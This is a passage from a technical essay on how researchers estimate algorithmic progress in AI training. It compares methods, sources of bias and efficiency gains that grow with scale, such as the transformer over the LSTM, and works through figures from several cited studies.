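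Developers could run out of money before they reach the bandwidth limit. At the September 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 40 percent utilization would cost about $49 billion, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the cost of 10³⁰ FLOP at more than a trillion dollars. Cheaper chips will lower these figures, but a forecast has to limit the size of a run to what developers can afford as well as what the hardware can complete in time.

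Raising the threshold for feasible runs therefore affects forecasts differently from raising utilization. An increase in utilization from 40 to 50 percent gives a developer 25 percent more compute right away, at any scale. Raising the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would do almost nothing for a run the size of Grok 4's, but it would let a developer who has reached the threshold and has the money to continue scale up another 150-fold, about three years of growth at the current rate, without a large loss of utilization.

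## How algorithmic progress is estimated from compute and performance

Researchers cannot observe the rate of algorithmic progress directly. A developer may disclose how much compute a model took and how well it performs, but researchers have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. They can estimate the rate of progress in three ways: fix a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it, fit a scaling law with a time trend to many models, or run experiments that test single changes to the training method. For language models, published central estimates range from about a threefold to a sixtyfold fall in required compute per year.

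### Tracking the least compute for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown measured how much training compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that drew wide attention to neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of images in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained the later classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to first reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. Over those seven years, the required compute halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold fall per year.

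This method needs no assumption about how performance depends on compute, but small choices affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Many of the later models reached the target exactly when the training schedule first cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often made these models look two to four times as efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy.

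The choice of performance target can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculate that the measured rate might vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. It might need vastly more compute to reach a hard target, which makes the gain look enormous. The rate also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in the compute needed over three years.

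### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results so that their estimate would not depend on a single performance target. In the formula, accuracy improves with the logarithm of compute and with publication year. One more year added 0.159 to their measure of effective compute, and one more unit of log compute added 0.154. A year of progress was therefore worth about 0.159/0.154 = 1.03 units of log compute, or 2.8 times as much compute. In their full analysis, they estimate that required compute halves every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

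Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate penalties for a finite model and finite data, and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/(N_eff)ᵅ + B/(D_eff)ᵝ

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. a and b are the rates at which methods improve at using parameters and data, respectively. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute per actual FLOP grows at the rate a + b, and required compute halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

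Both rates are ratios, like the one for image classifiers. Researchers estimate how much extra data lowers the loss by comparing models of different sizes, and how much time lowers it by comparing models from different years. If one year reduces the data term by 4 percent, and doubling the data does the same, then a year of progress is worth one doubling of data. An error in the estimated effect of scale therefore carries over into the estimated rate of progress.

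Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and three standard text collections. They compared around 90 versions of the law by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, which sets E to zero because the data did not determine its value, required compute halves every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is a 2.7-fold fall per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of roughly 2- to 6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the estimates for language (0.99 per year) and vision (0.92) are close when written as continuous growth rates.

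Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the fitted trend implies that algorithmic progress was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. The law also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that progress multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for estimates at several scales so that forecasters can drop this last assumption.

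### Testing one change at a time

Researchers can measure the compute-equivalent gain of a single change by experiment. They train the old method with several compute budgets, fit a curve to the losses, and read off how much compute the old method would need to match the new one.

As with GaLore and Muon, the result is very sensitive to tuning. If poor tuning leaves the old method's loss 1 percent too high, the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues gives the new method a 1.22-fold gain even if it is no better.

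Multiplying the gains from separate experiments does not necessarily give the total, because a technique's value depends on what it is combined with. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold saving in one image classifier from batch normalization, which rescales a network's intermediate results. When they removed it from ShuffleNet, a later classifier, the network did not learn at all. They suspected that without batch normalization, ShuffleNet would have needed more carefully chosen starting parameters.

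Statistical fits can also estimate the effect of single innovations, but much less precisely. Ho and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They conclude that experiments suit this purpose better. But experiments cover less of the total progress, because many small improvements in data and engineering have never been tested separately.

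### Estimates from benchmark scores

Recent studies have mostly replaced prediction loss with benchmark scores. Benchmarks are closer to what people use models for, but each one is informative only for a short time, until most models score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, an approach that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted

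score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because models overlap on some benchmarks, the scale can compare an early model with a recent one even if they never took the same test.

The next step relates capability to training compute:

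capability = k × ln(training compute) + q.

Here k is the benefit of scale and q is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. With this value of k, q rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models of their time, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

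The estimate is based on 12 Llama models from three families, and it varies by family. Llama 2's k of 0.20 implies a fourfold annual fall, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies a twentyfold annual fall. The table shows how much other choices affect the estimate.

| Method | Annual fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from the Llama families, models with the highest q | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
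| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, models with the highest q | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Lines through the least compute at fixed capability | about 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

Different values of k explain much of the disagreement. Using all models and ignoring their release dates gives a k of 0.22. This is probably too high, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes all of the improvement to compute. The regression that includes release date gives a k of only about 0.12. Compute and release date rise together, so the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

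Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates progress only from lines fitted to training compute over time. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. For each capability level, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed. An average with subjective weights corresponds to a fall of almost 60-fold per year, or a halving every two months.

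Some of the lines are unreliable because they rest on very few models. At one capability level, the slope implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe how such numbers can arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If this were one month of progress, the same rate over a year would give 5¹², or a 244 million-fold reduction. A more plausible explanation is that Grok 4 used an unusual amount of compute for its capability. Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold per year, lower than the headline figure, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

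Scher calls this catch-up progress: how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Forecasting the most capable models instead requires estimating what better methods add to the largest runs. The two can differ a lot. Catching up is easier because developers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the models that reached it first. A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs the catch-up rate to judge when smaller runs will become equally dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on such thresholds, quotes estimates of catch-up progress from 3- to 60-fold per year.

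*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports a similar contrast. It uses a regression on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to relate scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance among the best models, but the compute that major developers needed for a modest score, 15 percent above guessing, fell 50-fold.

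Progress shared by all developers was much smaller. The latest of three periods added 0.692 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and a tenfold increase in compute added 0.789. Shared progress over the whole study was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so this would be 3.5-fold per year. However, the whole gain appeared by the middle period, which makes a steady annual rate doubtful.

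Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls tenfold per year once post-training compute is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho based these figures on personal judgment, not a statistical model, and writes that they could change from day to day. One direct comparison in the review suggests a slower fall of 2- to 5-fold per year. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute.

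Ho also finds a tenfold annual rate hard to explain through algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, although the two architectures are fairly similar. Ho attributes much of the difference to better data and to gains that grow with scale. All the estimates here use models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

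### When budgets depend on algorithms

A fit with a time trend assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency differs up to 61-fold between developers. Among models from the same developer, they estimate that those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release period. Both differences are much larger than the shared progress over the entire study period, although they partly reflect specialization and errors in the compute estimates.

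If such differences were unrelated to how much compute developers use, they would only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related, because a developer can test its methods in small experiments before choosing the budget for a large run. The resulting bias can make estimates of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

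The developers with the best methods may also use the most data, perhaps because skilled teams attract the most money or build the best systems for collecting data. If so, their models do better for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data, which makes the estimated effect of data, β, too large. The annual rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so its estimate is too low.

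Suppose a developer with excellent methods trains on 1 trillion tokens, while a competitor with poor methods needs 10 trillion to reach the same loss. Using ten times as many tokens then appears to have no effect on loss, so the estimate of β, which measures the effect of data, is too small, and the estimated rate of progress is too high. This pattern could arise because a developer who is already ahead may see little reason to pay for a larger run.

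Whitfill simulated both cases with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 percent per year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ in the simulation.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, the rate of progress would be overstated about ninefold. Correcting the full 8.4-month estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time to more than six years. Whitfill presents the figure only as a first pass, since the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute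 the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues also provides weak evidence of a negative relationship between model size and efficiency. GPT-4.5, the largest model in the regression, is less efficient than expected for an OpenAI model of its date. Developers with larger models have somewhat lower efficiency on average, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the compute figures for closed models are rough guesses. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the bias, but not the part caused by differences between that developer's models.

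Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide which method gets which budget. Whitfill also suggests looking for events that changed developers' budgets without affecting their algorithms.

### Distillation, post-training and benchmark tuning

Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT and used 3 percent as much training compute. Counting only the small model's training, this is an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But a developer who first has to train BERT needs 103 percent of BERT's training compute in total. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model but does not by itself advance the frontier.

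The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues report ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning and distilling a larger model. The compute counted for Minitron 4B, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, does not include training that larger model.

Researchers disagree about whether to exclude distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis so that they could relate capability to the compute of the final run. Including them lowered their estimate only from sixfold to fivefold, but some distilled models probably remained in the main analysis, because developers often do not disclose distillation or the use of synthetic data. Scher included distilled models, arguing that future developers will also have stronger models to learn from.

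Post-training causes a different mismatch. It covers all training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Benchmark scores reflect its benefits, but developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. If a model used 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁵ for post-training, counting only pretraining makes it look twice as efficient as it was. The mismatch grows over time if newer models use more post-training.

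Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so part of their apparent training efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to use. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their data for this reason. The 2024 study largely avoided both problems by measuring text prediction, but its rate doesn't measure improvements in post-training, which may be a large part of recent progress.

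Developers may also tune models for well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from those they do not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of what the best models gain in a year, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. With a k of 0.168, however, 0.12 units correspond to a doubling of training compute. This is a one-time difference, so it biases the annual rate only if tuning has become more common.

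### What happens to memory and communication savings

A fit based on parameters, tokens, date and loss misses pure systems gains such as FlashAttention. If a developer uses the freed memory to train a larger model, the parameter count rises and the fit counts the improvement as scaling. The fit can count a technique as progress or regress only if the technique changes how much the model learns, as Muon and DiLoCo do.

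Tracking the least compute needed for a fixed result also misses systems gains when researchers calculate FLOP from the model and its data. Sometimes, though, they know only the chip-hours and have to assume a utilization. Suppose a run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and better communication between chips raises utilization from 30 to 40 percent, which cuts the chip-hours by a quarter. A researcher who still assumes 30 percent would calculate 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and mistake the faster communication for a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33.

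Counting every operation the hardware performs can cause the same error. When a developer frees enough memory to stop recomputing activations, the count falls by a quarter even though the training method is no more efficient at learning.

In an experiment, the result depends on whether researchers compare methods at equal FLOP or at equal cost. For example, a communication technique might need 5 percent more FLOP to reach the same loss but let each chip do useful arithmetic 1.3 times as fast. The table assumes H100 chips that start at 40 percent utilization and rent for $2 an hour.

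| | Ordinary training | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP for the same loss | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilization | 40% | 52% |
| Useful FLOP/s per chip | 396 trillion | 514 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 702,000 | 567,000 |
| Cost | $1.40 million | $1.13 million |

The compute-equivalent gain is 1/1.05, or 0.95, so the technique reduces efficiency by this measure. The cost gain is 1.3/1.05, or 1.24, so a developer who pays for chips should adopt it. With algorithmic progress at threefold per year, the extra FLOP would cancel about two weeks of progress, while the lower cost would be equivalent to more than two months of progress.

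The published methods would record only the loss in compute efficiency. A run with the technique would not set a record for the lowest compute at its performance level, because an ordinary run reaches the same level with fewer FLOP. Including the run in a fitted scaling law would slightly lower the trend. If the whole industry adopted the technique, measured algorithmic progress would fall by 5 percent even though training became cheaper.

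To get the effect right, a forecaster has to include both the 1.3-fold increase in training compute for the same money and the compute-equivalent gain of 0.95. Together they raise effective compute by a factor of 1.24.

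## Efficiency gains that grow with the scale of training

In the fitted time trends, a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. This is probably wrong for some of the most important methods. Anson Ho's Epoch AI review *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up just a few changes whose benefit grows with compute.

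### One invention, years of apparent progress

An efficiency gain that varies with scale can be written as a function of training compute, g(C). The old method needs g(C) times as much compute to match the new method trained with compute C. This gain grows with C if the new method's loss curve is steeper.

Take two methods whose loss above the unavoidable minimum E falls at slightly different rates:

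old method: L − E = k × (C/10¹⁸)^−0.05

new method: L − E = k × (C/10¹⁸)^−0.06

At 10¹⁸ FLOP the methods are equally good, so the gain is 1. With 100 times the compute, the new method cuts the reducible loss to 76 percent of k. The old method would need 100^(0.06/0.05), or 251 times the compute, to get there, so the gain is 2.5. In general

g(C) = (C/10¹⁸)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C/10¹⁸)^0.2,

which is 6.3 at 10²² FLOP and 16 at 10²⁴.

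Suppose researchers find the new method and then never improve anything again, while developers increase training compute fivefold a year. Efficiency measured against the old method would still rise by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, every year. A forecaster would see steady algorithmic progress of 38 percent a year, but all of it would come from that one invention, and it would end as soon as compute stopped growing. There would be no progress when measured against the new method.

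### From the LSTM to the transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, searched for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from a time trend. The figures below come from the paper's latest revision, which gives a total of 3,360-fold. The first version gave 6,930-fold, and some commentary still uses the older numbers.

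The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most parts made little difference. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, rotary position encodings (a way to represent each token's position) by 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67 compared with well-tuned stochastic gradient descent. The learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5 percent.

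Multiplying such factors overstates their combined effect. Based on the separate results, reverting four parts of the transformer at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. For that comparison, multiplying the separate factors gave a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. One likely reason is that an old part works worse in a modern model than it did in the models of its own time. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. The measured values above come from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7 for the four parts and 5.9 for the LSTM.

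Other papers estimate gains of a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, 3 from better data and 1.6 from better tokenization. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76, which is about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

To see whether scale could account for the difference, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The best loss at each level of compute followed these curves:

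modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^−0.089

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the changes made since 2017 saved roughly the same share of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. Solving for the compute an LSTM would need to match the modern transformer gives an efficiency gain that grows as C^0.39, from about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 37× at 10¹⁷ and 220× at 10¹⁹.

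The other scale-dependent change is the better split of compute between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The older rule from Kaplan and colleagues puts most additional compute into a larger model, which becomes more wasteful as total compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from the published loss formula instead of running experiments. They found that the newer split improves efficiency by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

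The table shows how the gains combine at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget used for 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

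Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress per year from 2012 to 2023. It is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small improvements might explain the gap. For a developer who never trains with more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives over ten years.

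The choice of reference method matters as much here as in the example with two curves. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more and more compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice that of dense transformers.

That constant factor of 2 is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both the gain grows with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, uses published curves to estimate a 3-fold gain for models that use one in 8 of their experts and a 6-fold gain for models that use one in 32. To reach these gains, the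 models need three and six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, respectively, so a comparison at equal ratios understates the gains. If the gain grows with scale, progress relative to dense transformers has not been zero.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve requires a much longer extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer at that budget, more than 100 million times the compute used for the largest LSTM the team trained.

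Small errors in the slopes can therefore greatly change the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficient in the formula fixed instead. The narrower range is more informative, because the second test also changes the predicted losses at scales where the team had measurements, but it still includes the original 22,000.

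The statistical error of the fits is at most 0.001 on each exponent, so the main risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. The team searched for good learning rates at many sizes and found that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. Still, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. A better recipe might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the extrapolated gain. The experiments could instead understate the gain, because they used sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to use distant text.

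Earlier work disagrees on whether architecture changes the slope of the scaling curve. In speech models, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in slope between several translation models, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid. If a forecast had to rest on this evidence, I would say that the transformer's gain over the LSTM very likely grows with compute, but that its size at large amounts of compute is known at best to within a factor of ten.

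All of this concerns pretraining. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning probably also depends on scale, because the method can reinforce correct answers only if the model already produces some. However, it knows of no measurement of how the gain varies with compute.

### Weak evidence from two model sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They class the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, and estimate from published results that the transformer gives a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain and mixture-of-experts models a 7- to 11-fold gain. They class rotary encodings and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range,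 as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

The team then trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and measured how many steps models using each technique took to match a baseline's final loss. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between attention heads.

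| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues see the first two rows as confirmation that some techniques need scale, but this evidence is thin. The larger model has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and neither technique beat the baseline at either size. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a finished model generates text, so training loss is a poor test of its value. The techniques labeled compute-independent lost much of their advantage in the larger model, which does not fit that label. The results for sparse attention contradict each other. In the larger model,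 it reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which means a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The team did not test mixture-of-experts models or the transformer itself, which have the largest numbers in its survey.

Henry Josephson, a member of the team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), arguing that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. The team's own survey suggests otherwise. The smaller version of the original transformer was trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and translated as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This more than 20-fold gain was visible in a run that used less than a hundred-millionth of Grok 4's compute.

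A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to discover in small experiments if researchers test a method at several sizes and extrapolate the curves. Josephson reports this objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, and replies that an experiment on hundreds of H100 chips is small only by the standards of a leading developer. Both may be right, because measuring the slopes of these curves takes far less compute than a full training run but more than many academic groups have.

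### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the two main sources of progress, model recipes and training data. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

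In training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better models. The two hardly interacted, so they multiply to a total gain of about 44, or 1.9-fold per year. This is well below the usual estimate of threefold per year, which is consistent with part of the progress appearing only in larger runs.

The gain from better data may also depend on scale. Patel and Han suspect that it shrinks as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of only 3 for the gain from data, based on comparisons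 of web collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

The amount of data has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 5.8 trillion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText more than 600 times. For large runs, the newer collections are valuable mainly because they are big. It is therefore hard to tell whether the factor of 12.0 would be larger or smaller for large runs.

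Patel and Han also warn against concluding from the 3.7 figure that model research was unimportant. They think this research mainly made it possible to use larger amounts of compute at all, by keeping training stable and preventing memory and bandwidth from running out.

### Removing obstacles to larger runs

Beren Millidge's essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that architecture research is more about removing whatever would stop a model from growing than about lowering the loss at a fixed size. One of its examples is QK norm. In an attention layer, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is and then exponentiates the scores. The scores vary more in larger models, and the exponentiated values can exceed what short number formats can represent, which makes the loss jump. QK norm rescales the numbers used to compute the scores. It barely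 changes the loss of a small model, but Millidge considers it vital for stable training at scale.

Mixture-of-experts models remove a different obstacle, the need to use every parameter on every token. Storing parameters takes few resources compared with the arithmetic and memory traffic of using them. According to the essay, the largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones have about 10 trillion.

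Millidge suspects that such obstacles usually begin as small inefficiencies and compound with scale until further growth becomes nearly impossible. If so, removing one might improve results in a small experiment by only 1 or 2 percent, which ordinary tuning errors would hide. The essay draws on experience training models and does not measure these gains. A companion essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), adds that smooth scaling laws appear only once the objective, data, architecture, optimizer and computing infrastructure are all good enough, and that infrastructure is now often the hardest part.

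Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses much of this, writing that algorithmic progress is "only partially captured by scalar FLOP-efficiency metrics". They note that some advances save only time and energy, that some normalization methods matter more for stability than for efficiency, and that splitting a model across chips makes large runs feasible.

Savings in memory and communication are the clearest cases of gains that grow with scale. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention saved almost no FLOP at either model size, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. The speed-up therefore grew from 1.28 to 1.51 times. Sharding the optimizer state with ZeRO has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1 at every scale, but it lets developers train models whose optimizer state would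 not fit on any single chip.

When a method changes what the model learns, its efficiency gain can depend on scale. DiLoCo's loss of efficiency with eight replicas shrank as models grew, so a researcher who tested it only on a small model might have rejected it. GaLore may show the opposite trend.

A forecaster should enter a pure feasibility gain as additional training compute. If a new way of storing the optimizer state raises the limit on a developer's training runs from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the effective compute of the largest possible run rises fourfold because its training compute does. A forecast that extrapolates historical growth in training compute already includes the effect of many such techniques, because that growth depended on them. Adding a separate factor for these techniques would count them twice.

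### Two formulas for capability

With A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, forecasts based on effective compute use the formula

capability = A × T.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so capability is 10,000 under either formula. Researchers double A in the first year, and developers double T in the second.

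| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After the first year | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| After the second year | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Forecasters usually calculate A as capability divided by compute. If the second formula is true, they get 100 after the first year and 200 after the second. The progress seems to happen in the second year, when researchers discovered nothing and developers only bought more chips, and it would not have appeared without those chips.

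The measured curves lie between these extremes. With a fixed method, capability grows in proportion to T under the first formula and, as long as compute is the limit, in proportion to T² under the second. The transformer's capability, expressed as the compute an LSTM would need to match it, grows roughly in proportion to T^1.4.

The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That is fair for the transformer within the tested range, but the result gives little evidence about methods that researchers have yet to find. The paper also notes that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Past progress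 at a fixed scale would then underestimate what researchers could achieve under a lasting limit on compute.

### Comparing methods at the earlier compute level

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how a developer could correct for this when estimating how fast methods would improve if compute stayed constant. That rate matters for models in which automated research speeds up progress faster than chips can accumulate. Davidson uses invented numbers.

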